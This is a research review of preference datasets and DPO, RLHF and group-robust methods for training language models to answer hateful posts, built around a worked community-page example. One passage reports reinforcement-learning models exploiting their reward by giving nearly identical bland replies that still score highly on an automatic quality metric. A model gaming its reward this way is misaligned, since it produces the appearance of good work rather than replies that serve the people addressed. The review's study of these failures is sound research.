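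People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards reason and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sampling the models' words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values in their answers.

Dataset builders usually generate each candidate reply independently. Suppose a model answers the community post with something like reply A 95% of the time and something like reply B 5% of the time. Four independent attempts will all resemble A in 81% of cases (0.95⁴), so most raters would never see a B. In negatively correlated sampling, having one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that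 represent diverse values." After writing a secular reply, the model can then make the next one different.

Sets of four independently sampled replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, and one that stressed security 30% of the time. When the four replies were written together, those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn from the result. They had GPT-4o choose between replies to PRISM's prompts as if it held one particular set of values, and trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, expressed the intended values hardly more often than untrained ones. Models fine-tuned on replies that a single model had written together won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the test isolates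 the effect of the candidate replies but does not show that people would notice the difference.

Community Alignment, which the team first released in July 2025, uses this method. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so a developer can see when raters split six to four. PRISM usually has one rater per prompt, so a developer can't tell whether two people disagree or just asked different questions. Community Alignment's raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing, so a developer could sometimes learn whether the minority found a reply rude or dull.

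Community Alignment is better than PRISM for studying disagreement between people, but it may be no better for choosing between A and B. Its prompts cover everyday uses of a chatbot, not attacks on a neighbour. Movva and colleagues found that its replies differ mainly in content, such as budget versus luxury travel, and have a fairly consistent style. PRISM's replies differ more in tone and in whether they answer at all. A and B differ in both content and tone. A developer could change the instruction to ask for four replies to a hateful post that vary in how firm they are and whom they address. The greater variation should also reduce the risk that DPO makes the chosen reply less likely.

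### Who wrote the counterspeech

Counterspeech datasets contain hateful posts, but most are in English or other Western languages. The best-known family is CONAN, which began in 2019 as a multilingual collection of responses to hate speech. A 2021 successor covers several targets of hate and has 5,003 English pairs, each consisting of a hateful post and one reply. Its creators combined a language model's output with expert review. To use this dataset for DPO, a developer also has to find a worse reply to each post or have a model write one.

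| Dataset | Messages | Who wrote the replies | Who judged them | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Participants' own messages to a chatbot | 21 models | 1,500 Prolific participants | 99% English |
| Community Alignment | Everyday prompts, some set in advance | Models, mostly asked for diverse values | 3,603 paid raters | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| CONAN successor, 2021 | Hate speech against several targets | A language model, with expert review | Experts | English |
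| *PANDA* | Chinese posts labelled hateful | Six models, with human edits | Four women | Mandarin Chinese |

*PANDA* extends this work to Chinese. The researchers found six Chinese hate speech datasets but could use only three, mainly because of licences. They had a Llama model score the posts for hatefulness and kept the longer, more hateful ones, which left 2,974 posts. Six language models then wrote replies, with random Chinese words added to their input to vary the replies. The JudgeLM model chose four replies to each post to send to the dataset's raters.

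The raters were four Han Chinese women from two provinces. As women, they belong to one of the groups under attack, since one of the source datasets consists of sexist comments. But nobody from the ethnic minorities that some posts target rated the replies. The researchers acknowledge that the group was too narrow and may have affected what the dataset treats as effective counterspeech.

JudgeLM tended to rank the replies the women preferred below other models' replies. It seemed to rank replies higher when they repeated or rephrased much of the hateful post. One post mocked a Russian woman who taught English in Shenyang and dated Black men. The human-written reply said that a person's choice of partner was no reason to criticise them. The model's reply praised her effort and her work in the community, which the post had never mentioned. JudgeLM ranked the model's reply higher. A developer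 who used these rankings to make preference pairs would have marked the model's reply as chosen and the human one as rejected.

The posts were a bigger problem. The women had time to check only 785 of them, and judged 41% to be hate speech, 31% to be counterspeech that the original datasets had mislabelled, and the rest to be neither. If the unchecked posts have the same proportions, nearly 700 of them come from people who were opposing hate. Training a model on those pairs would mean training it to argue with people who had defended the targets.

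## Training experiments: models tuned to answer hostility

Few researchers have trained a model on preference pairs to answer hostile posts. *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one direct attempt, an entry in a shared task on writing counterspeech in English, Italian, Spanish and Basque. The paper presents it as the first use of DPO for counterspeech.

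### Support for the hate as the rejected reply

For each language, the organisers supplied 396 hateful posts for training and 100 for the final test, each with a suitable reply and five sentences of background information. Wadhwa and colleagues used the supplied reply as the chosen one and had GPT-4o write the rejected one, a sentence or two that supported the hate without repeating it. On the community page, the rejected reply might be a second neighbour's comment that immigrants get the best school places too. Replies A and B would both be clearly better than that comment, so using it as the rejected reply, like using an insult, doesn't determine which of the two the model should prefer.

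The team first fine-tuned Llama 3 to imitate the supplied replies, then ran DPO for 80 passes through the pairs. They did this with the base model and with a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. DPO seemed to make the instruction-trained version worse, so they didn't submit it. They don't explain why DPO might have had this effect, but the run combined long training with replies that the model did not write itself, and Ren and Sutherland warn about both.

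The table shows the base model's results before and after DPO. JudgeLM is an LLM judge, and ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording matches the supplied reply. Higher is better for both.

| Language | JudgeLM before DPO | JudgeLM after DPO | ROUGE-L before DPO | ROUGE-L after DPO | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 1191 | 48.3 | 51.8 | +41% |
| Italian | 830 | 1004 | 42.6 | 47.5 | +27% |
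| Basque | 1107.5 | 1145 | 25.6 | 30.9 | +19% |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 873 | 45.6 | 45.3 | +25% |

The JudgeLM score rose by more than a fifth in English and Italian, rose slightly in Basque and fell slightly in Spanish. Wadhwa and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the DPO model did best on every metric. In Basque, the instruction-following version scored 1158 without DPO.

Replies also became longer in every language, most of all in English, where the score rose most. JudgeLM may have scored replies higher for being longer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish replies became a quarter longer and their score did not rise. No people rated the replies, so it is hard to tell how much of the English improvement a reader would notice.

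It's also unclear what the results show about transfer between languages. The Italian gain would be impressive if all the training was in English, as the abstract says. But the published instruction to GPT-4o is to write rejected replies for a Basque dataset, and the paper's figure of 1,500 training examples is more consistent with training in four languages than in one.

The sample replies reveal more than the scores. One test post read "Jews are less than animals." Before DPO, the model answered that every religion upholds the equal dignity of human beings, then added a muddled sentence about teaching people not to define God. After DPO, it kept the first sentence and turned the second into a challenge that began "Are you saying that you are not aware of it". Wadhwa and colleagues consider this an improvement because the new reply confronts the poster and is "more assertive". Neither reply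 mentions Jews, and both take most of their wording from the background sentences.

In another example, a post called for all Muslims to be deported. Before DPO, the model replied that a violent minority does not make all Muslims guilty. After DPO, its reply included the claim that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". The background text had quoted Muslims who said that ISIS members were not true Muslims. The tuned model turned this religious judgment into a statistic that the poster could easily ridicule.

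This training therefore moved the model away from reply A. The chosen replies opposed the hateful posts and the rejected ones supported them, so DPO trained the model towards opposition but not towards calm. That may suit counterspeech meant for bystanders, but it isn't training for de-escalation, which the paper lists among the aims of counterspeech.

### Training on what happens next

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, came closer to de-escalation by training for the conversation that follows a reply. They chose two outcomes. One was a follow-up conversation with little incivility, and the other was the hateful poster coming back with a comment that wasn't hateful. They scored incivility with the formula

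$$S = 0.8\sum_i \sqrt{u_i} \;-\; 0.2\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}$$

Here u_i and c_i are the numbers of uncivil and civil comments that person i wrote after the reply. Because of the square roots, comments from several people count for more than the same number from one person. If one neighbour posts four uncivil comments, the first sum is 2, but if four neighbours post one each, it is 4. With these weights, it takes four civil neighbours to cancel out one uncivil one. A thread in which nobody comments again scores 0, which is better than the 0.2 for a thread with one uncivil commenter and three civil ones.

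The researchers calculated these outcomes for Reddit threads and trained a classifier to predict each one from the hateful comment and the reply. The classifiers are imperfect. In earlier research, similar ones scored 0.66 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, at picking which of two replies to a hateful comment led to the more civil conversation.

Hong and colleagues then tried several ways to get better replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. They asked for a good outcome in the prompt, sometimes generating ten replies and keeping the one the classifier scored highest. They fine-tuned the model on existing counterspeech, including real Reddit replies that had been followed by good outcomes. They also used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 points for a reply with a predicted good outcome, 1 for a middling one and 0 for a bad one, minus a penalty for moving away from the original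 model. The table shows how often the classifiers predicted each outcome.

| Source of the reply | Civil follow-up | Return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for counterspeech | 23% | 18% |
| Request for a civil follow-up | 54% | 49% |
| Same request, best of ten replies | 86% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit replies with civil follow-ups | 18% | 35% |
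| Reinforcement learning for civility | 77% | 71% |
| Crowd workers | 27% | 37% |

The two methods that scored highest for civility used the classifier to choose or reward replies, and the same classifier then graded them. Some of the gain must come from replies that suit the classifier's quirks. Hong and colleagues considered it difficult and arguably unethical to post the replies in real threads, though other researchers have since tested generated replies live.

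Their human evaluation gave almost the opposite ranking. Two graduate assistants read 50 replies from each of three methods and judged whether each reply was likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation. They said yes to 80% of the replies from the model fine-tuned on CONAN, 72% of those from reinforcement learning and only 54% of those from the best-of-ten method, which the classifier had scored highest. Many of the best-of-ten replies were written as essays, letters or scripts that people wouldn't post on Reddit. The assistants were also guessing at the replies' effects, and they initially agreed on only 64% of the replies.

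A model fine-tuned on Reddit replies with civil follow-ups scored lower on predicted civility than the same model without fine-tuning. Perhaps many of those threads were calming down anyway. The training data also included no replies with uncivil follow-ups. Hong and colleagues did not try DPO on pairs of replies to the same comment, where the preferred reply would be the one with the more civil follow-up.

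Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit its reward. When this training started from a model already fine-tuned on crowd workers' replies, the resulting models hardly varied their wording, so they must have answered very different posts in nearly the same way. One of them still got the highest score of any method on an automatic measure of writing quality, which covers grammar, repetition and focus within each reply but does not penalise a model for giving everyone the same answer.

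*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) examined replies from this reinforcement learning method more closely, again with Llama 2. The replies were the most polite of the six kinds tested, which included replies by crowd workers and ordinary Reddit users. They were also vague, with a median score of 1.5 out of 5 for how specifically they addressed the hateful post. A typical line was "I encourage you to strive for inclusivity, empathy, and respect for all people." Replies from fine-tuned models mostly scored between 3 and 4 for specificity. Two research assistants could nearly always tell the reinforcement learning replies from human ones but had trouble doing so with replies from the fine-tuned models.

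Training on predicted outcomes therefore seems to have produced a blander version of reply A. Such a reply might calm the poster on the community page, or it might sound like an automatic message from the council.

### Forecasting whether the poster returns

The quality of this kind of training depends on how well a classifier can forecast people's reactions. Song, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Discord*, studied this problem using 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and counterspeech from 42 Reddit communities. The hateful poster came back without hate in 47% of cases, with more hate in 20%, and did not come back in 33%.

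These figures look encouraging for counterspeech, but they leave out most conversations because the researchers excluded replies that nobody answered. "Stayed away" therefore means others kept talking without the poster. The researchers used software to label hate, which could count a sarcastic comment as a return without hate. They also recorded only the poster's immediate reaction.

Posters were more likely to return after replies with more uses of "you", more expressions of uncertainty and more negative emotion, and less likely to return after positive replies. Those who returned were more likely to post hateful comments after replies with exclamations, aggression or words about causes, and less likely to after replies with words linked to respect. The result for words about causes conflicts with the one from r/ChangeMyView, where people have asked for arguments. The wording may not have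 provoked the hateful comments, because the worst posts may attract the most argumentative replies.

The best classifier scored 0.77 at predicting which of the three outcomes would occur, compared with 0.31 for always guessing the most common one. It was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on several related tasks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.46 after fine-tuning and 0.33 without it, so an LLM judge may not be able to tell how a hostile person will react. Larger and newer models may do better, but the study did not include them.

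The same BERT model scored 0.73 when given only the hateful comment, and adding the reply raised this by just 0.04. Much of the forecast therefore depends on what the poster had already written, which is the same for every candidate reply. A reward used to choose between A and B has to capture the difference the reply makes, and a high overall score is weak evidence that it does.

About half of the best classifier's errors in a sample involved rhetorical questions. Wadhwa and colleagues' DPO model had learned to ask a rhetorical question. If a developer used this classifier as a reward, it would be least reliable on some of the most confrontational replies.

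### Learning from civil and uncivil arguments

The training text can change a model's tone even when nobody marks any reply as chosen or rejected. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2026) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Twitter replies to members of the US Congress, on posts from r/ChangeMyView, or on both, and had each version write political arguments from keywords. The models weren't answering anyone, so the experiment tests how they argue rather than whether they calm people down.

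Churina and Jaidka scored the arguments with Perspective and compared them with people's posts. They also tested prompting GPT-3.5 with a few examples instead of training it. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the argument | Respect | Compassion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on r/ChangeMyView | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Model fine-tuned on r/ChangeMyView | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Model prompted with r/ChangeMyView examples | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
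| People on Twitter | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Model fine-tuned on Twitter | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Model prompted with Twitter examples | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The fine-tuned models picked up much of the tone of their platforms. The Reddit version's replies were considerably more respectful and compassionate than the Twitter version's, and more curious. They acknowledged other viewpoints about twice as often, though this was rare in both. This is good evidence that the composition of the training data affects tone.

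The evidence on toxicity is weaker than the paper suggests. The abstract describes the Reddit model as safer and says that mixing the two platforms amplified toxicity. In these scores, the Reddit model was slightly more toxic than the Twitter one, and the mixed model scored 0.18, about the same as the people whose posts it learned from. Churina and Jaidka did find that the Twitter model made more personal attacks, a difference that an average toxicity score can hide.

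Prompting produced much less toxic text than fine-tuning, but it also removed most of the disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 12 for how strongly an argument criticised another view, people and fine-tuned models scored about 8, while every prompted model with a reported score was below 2. One model told to be polite wrote "Let's start a conversation and share ideas" and added hashtags calling a politician a crook. A developer who wanted a model to write something like reply B could therefore find the fine-tuned version too hostile and the prompted one too agreeable.

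### Pairs from votes, ratings and simulated conversations

Developers can also get preference pairs from readers' votes. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLUMI* to train a writing assistant for people who answer posts on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for people in crisis. Because the posters are distressed rather than hostile, the results show how the method works but not whether it would calm a quarrel.

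The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on 42,503 well-rated comments. For direct preference optimization (DPO), they paired comments in the top 2% by votes with comments in the bottom 15% from the same thread, at least 15 points apart. They also paired popular human replies with the model's own replies, which they used as the rejected examples. This gave 4,390 pairs. In a second round, paid raters scored replies for readability, empathy, connection, practical help and safety, which gave another 675 pairs.

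Kim and colleagues trained their model much more gently than the counterspeech team did. They went through the first set of pairs once, rather than 80 times, and changed the model in steps a hundredth of the size. They also added an imitation loss, which should help stop the chosen replies from becoming less likely.

After the second round of training, paid raters gave the model 4.41 out of 5 for empathy and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano 4.34, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scored far higher than the original Reddit comments. The raters' preference for AI replies conflicts with the first round of training, which had marked popular human comments as chosen and the model's replies as rejected. In the second round, the raters' scores would mostly have reversed that preference. Reddit voters and the paid raters seem to have valued different things.

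The average reply also grew from 239 words after the first round to 331 after the second. The original comments averaged 215. People in crisis may welcome a long reply, but on the community page it could read like a lecture.

Kim and colleagues warn that votes may show "what feels good to bystanders" instead of what helps the person in distress, and could reinforce harmful behaviour in communities that reward it. On the community page, votes could make the chosen reply one that agrees with the poster, which is the kind Wadhwa and colleagues used as the rejected reply.

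A companion model revised people's comments, and raters preferred its version to the original in 82% of comparisons. But they gave it only 2.89 out of 5 for staying consistent with the original content and 2.67 for keeping the writer's style. Rewrites of comments on hostile threads had the same problem. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses such rewrites as DPO training data, with a soothing version of each doctor's answer as the chosen reply and the original as the rejected one.

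A developer can simulate what each reply leads to instead of asking which one people like. Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, used this method to train a model as a counsellor in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people talk themselves into changing a habit. At each turn, the model wrote several replies. Software continued the conversation from each one for five more steps, with GPT-3.5 playing a patient who smoked or was obese. GPT-3.5 then scored each continuation. If the scores differed enough, the replies that led to the highest and lowest scores became the chosen and rejected replies. The researchers ran DPO on these pairs and repeated the process seven times.

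Training the counsellor, based on Llama-2-7B, to look ahead raised its score from 3.45 to 3.98 on GPT-3.5's scale. The best version trained without looking ahead reached 3.78. There is only modest evidence that looking ahead helped, because the difference between the two trained versions was statistically significant for the patient's relationship with the counsellor but not overall.

The method could be adapted to hostile threads, since it chooses replies by their consequences. But GPT-3.5 generated both the consequences and the grades, and the questions it answered were mostly about whether the patient felt satisfied and understood. Reply B would fail one of them, which asked whether the counsellor had avoided judging the patient. The experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with flattering chatbots suggests that satisfying a poster does not necessarily make them calmer.

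*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) addresses a similar problem in preference-tuned counselling models. It applies DPO to moments when a client argues against changing. According to its title, such models can become more attuned to the client but less persistent in pursuing the goal. On the community page, a model with this problem would show understanding towards the poster but stop defending the immigrants.

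This work on resistant clients seems to be the closest DPO research has come to de-escalation in 2026. Sun and colleagues do aim at de-escalation, but they use written instructions and don't change the model.

### Newer models and better instructions

The language models trained to write replies or arguments in these experiments all date from 2023 or 2024. Even *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) uses a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Current models follow instructions much better, so a developer starting today should first test whether a good prompt is enough.

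*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) shows how much a prompt can matter, even without any training. Three native speakers per language compared counterspeech that the model Ministral wrote under four prompting strategies. In English, one strategy won 42 of 75 votes and another won only 2. Average effectiveness scores ranged from 3.09 to 4.40 out of 5. Schmidt and Koch also note that prompting large models has beaten fine-tuning smaller ones in some earlier counterspeech studies, although no method is best everywhere.

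A fair test of preference tuning would compare it with a carefully prompted version of the same model. Wadhwa and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, only with supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues did test prompts, and found that asking the model for a reply that would lead to a civil follow-up more than doubled the predicted rate of such follow-ups without any fine-tuning.

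Such a test would also need better scores. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every method that Hong and colleagues tried, while predicted civility ranged from 10% to 86%. The two models with the lowest predicted civility had some of the highest similarity scores. Their replies resembled those written by crowd workers, many of which were stock phrases such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable." Similarity to that sentence doesn't measure whether a reply is true, whether the target feels defended or whether the poster calms down. An LLM judge can assess more than wording, but its ratings don't measure what people did after reading the reply either.

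Even with a perfect measure of the outcome, one model might not suit everyone. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) observes that RLHF and DPO work for general safety but less well where users disagree about which language is harmful or necessary. If a town's long-standing residents favoured reply A and its immigrants favoured reply B, both groups would still get the same model, and its answer would depend on how the developer had combined their preferences.

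## Pooling, weighting or separating the judgments of different groups

In a hypothetical example, long-standing residents make up 80% of the people who rate replies for the community page, and immigrants make up the other 20%. Long-standing residents prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time, and immigrants prefer it 10% of the time. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of them. DPO trained on these pooled comparisons would learn to favor A, even though immigrants choose B 90% of the time.

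### How a 58% vote becomes near-certain behaviour

To fit this vote, the Bradley–Terry model has to score A higher than B by log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. The model that best satisfies the DPO objective then has these odds of writing A instead of B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{0.58}{0.42}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

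With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the model's odds of writing A rather than B are 1.38 to the power of 10, or about 25 to 1. When it writes one of the two replies, it writes A about 96% of the time, even though B won 42% of the comparisons.

The exponent causes this. If β were 1, the model would write A 58% of the time, in line with the vote. With a smaller β, a high score matters more, so the model writes the higher-scoring reply nearly every time. The loss also can't capture disagreement among the raters. A town where everyone leaned slightly towards A would produce the same 58% as this one, where most people lean towards A and the rest strongly prefer B.

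| Immigrants' share of comparisons | Comparisons won by A | Odds at the DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | A by about 4,800 to 1 |
| 20% | 58% | A by 25 to 1 |
| 30% | 52% | A by 2.2 to 1 |
| 33.3% | 50% | Even |
| 40% | 46% | B by 5 to 1 |
| 100% | 10% | B by about 3.5 billion to 1 |

In practice, training usually stops before a model reaches these odds. The winning reply changes once immigrants supply more than a third of the comparisons. If a developer counted each of the immigrants' comparisons twice, their share would rise from 20% to exactly a third, producing a tie. The choice of whom to recruit and how to weight their judgments can therefore determine which reply wins before anyone has rated one.

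### What pooled votes measure

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. Here the hidden context is whether the rater is an immigrant. They prove that if every pair of replies is equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled choices ranks replies by Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank.

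If the dataset contains only A and B, the reply with more votes ranks first, but adding other replies can change their order. Suppose a developer adds reply D, which is reply B without the housing figure. A beats D 62% of the time, and B beats D 90% of the time because it makes the same point with evidence. B now ranks first, with an average win rate of 66% to A's 60%, even though A still wins 58% of direct comparisons with B. Filling a dataset with weak versions of firm replies would therefore help the best firm reply.

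Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants reply A to win could claim to prefer reply C, the insult, to reply B, which would lower B's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to do this.

Votes also don't record how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. That saves the majority a little time but could leave a poorer student unable to afford college.

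Something similar can happen on the community page. If everyone within a group has the same scores, A leads by 0.85 for long-standing residents and B leads by 2.20 for immigrants. When immigrants make up 30% of raters, A wins 52% of the pooled comparisons, but B's average score is about 0.07 points higher (0.3 × 2.20 − 0.7 × 0.85). At the original 20%, A leads on both measures. This calculation assumes a point means the same to both groups, which comparisons can't establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context don't always contain enough information to rank replies by average score.

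Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can lower average satisfaction. They assign each reply a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the best average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

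The answer depends on how reliably people choose the reply they like more. Gölz and colleagues call this constant β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO, so it is written as s here. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

When s is 5, someone who values one reply 0.2 more than another picks it 73% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. The distortion of DPO and RLHF can reach roughly s when s is large, about twice the bound, even without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with s or have no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs of replies.

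An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does reach the bound. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. However, these results describe the worst imaginable population and are little guide to a particular town, and raising the average does not protect the immigrants. If A and B were the only replies, Nash learning would favour A too, because A wins 58% of the time.

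A developer can at least look for hidden disagreement before training. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between replies accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the data used one standard, but only 53% when it mixed the two. If data from the community page produced a similarly low figure, the developer would have reason to find out which raters disagree.

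### Telling the model which community it is writing for

Developers who know which group each rater belongs to can use that information in several ways. The rest of this section describes experiments on Reddit questions, general conversations with chatbots, opinion surveys and, in one case, coffee, but none that tested replies to hostile posts.

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) put the name of a subreddit before each message during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Every probability π(y | x) in the DPO loss becomes π(y | g, x), where g is the community. The same pair of comments can then have opposite labels in two communities without the labels cancelling out. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. In each pair, the chosen comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the rejected one despite appearing later, when fewer people were likely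 to see it.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on these pairs and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. The table shows how often the method beat DPO without community names, and how often its answers won when the researchers gave it a random community's name instead of the right one.

| Subject of the subreddits | Wins against plain DPO | Wins with a random name against the right name |
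|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Human raters also preferred the method's answers to plain DPO's, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But the raters were guessing what a subreddit's users would upvote, and about four in ten were new to the subreddit they judged.

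Giving a reward model the community's name made it only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate at predicting which comment real voters preferred. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped less when the question already made the community clear. The name could matter more for hostile posts. The post about council houses, for example, would read the same on a page run by a landlords' association as on one run by a refugee charity.

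In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show why a model needs examples from both sides of a dilemma. They trained small models on dilemmas such as whether to take a risk, with the user's preference stated in the input. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on only one side of each dilemma picked the right answer 85% of the time for that side and 35% for the other. Training on both sides raised these figures to 88% and 82%.

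Conditioning would give each group on the community page its own preferred reply, but it would exaggerate both preferences. Among long-standing residents, the odds for A would be 4,800 to 1, even though they choose B three times in ten. Conditioning suits a private adviser or a tool that rewrites one person's draft. But both groups read a public reply, so the developer can only condition on the page, and the 80% outvote the 20% again. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each subreddit as uniform, because Reddit publishes only vote totals.

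A community's norms may also be hostile. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method could learn a community's stereotypes and reinforce echo chambers. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), ordinary users' votes on general chatbot-comparison sites do not seem to favour polite replies, unlike other preference datasets, and do little to encourage less harmful ones.

A developer can solve part of this problem by removing every pair in which the chosen reply attacks someone, then letting the community decide between the remaining replies. That would exclude reply C everywhere, but it would not protect reply B on a page where most residents want the newcomers gone, because they could vote B down without approving any insults. To protect B there, the developer would have to give the targets' judgments more weight than the page's vote does.

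### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how pooling judgments affects a small group. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters with conflicting preferences about style and trained one reward model on all the choices. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%.

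Their remedy gives each group its own reward model. If nobody recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm sorts raters by their choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. The language model then learns to raise the score of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

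Here r_u is the reward model for group u. The resulting model beat the untuned one 57.5% of the time by the larger group's standards and 60% by the smaller group's. A model trained on the two groups' pooled choices, in a ratio of ten to one, beat the untuned one 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. Compared with pooling, the smaller group gained about 15 points and the larger one lost nothing, but the test had only 50 prompts and GPT-4 judged the results.

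A model can satisfy two groups with the same reply when their preferences are compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. The max-min model satisfied both groups, since a review can be short and positive. On the community page, the model can write only A or B, so it has to alternate between them to serve both groups.

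How often the model should write each reply depends on how the developer compares the groups. If the developer ignores the penalty and counts each group's less-liked reply as 0, both groups do equally well when the model writes A 72% of the time. If the developer instead puts both groups on a scale from 0 to 1, the model should write each reply half the time. A third reply could work better than alternating, but someone would have to add it to the dataset. It might acknowledge the housing shortage, give the figure and say that nobody should have to leave.

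Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same principle to DPO without separate reward models. If D_g is the set of comparisons from group g, they look for

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{g} \; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Training gives more weight to groups with high losses and adjusts for group size, so a small group doesn't lose out by supplying fewer pairs.

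On the community page, this leaves the model's odds of writing A or B unchanged if nothing in the prompt shows which group it is answering. Any move towards A raises the immigrants' loss above its starting value of 0.693, and any move towards B does the same to the long-standing residents' loss, so the best compromise is not to move. The immigrants' weight settles at one third, the same share that produced a tie before. A model that wrote A 19 times as often as B before training still does so afterwards. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by naming the group in the prompt, so their method depends on conditioning too.

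A variant with a different loss, tested on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, the experiment always used a country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which left out the views of everyone there who disagreed. The paper also acknowledges that focusing on the worst-served group may be overly conservative and lower average performance.

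Worst-group methods can also give the most weight to the group with the least data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a PRISM rater who scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. If the smallest group has only a few raters and they are this inconsistent, weighting the group more heavily magnifies the effect of their inconsistency.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculated how much data small groups need. Their method trains one model that takes account of a user's groups, which may overlap (an immigrant may also be a council tenant). It gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. For a group that makes up a share p of T raters, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(Tp). A group that is 2% of the population therefore needs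 about ten times as many raters overall as one that is 20% to reach the same error. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

Strong preferences can be measured with much less data. If immigrants pick B nine times in ten, a sample of ten making one comparison each would produce a majority for B more than 99% of the time. Developers can also recruit more people from a small group than its share of the population and decide afterwards how much weight to give their judgments. Weaker preferences, spread over hundreds of different posts, would still be hard to measure.

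### A separate reward model for each country

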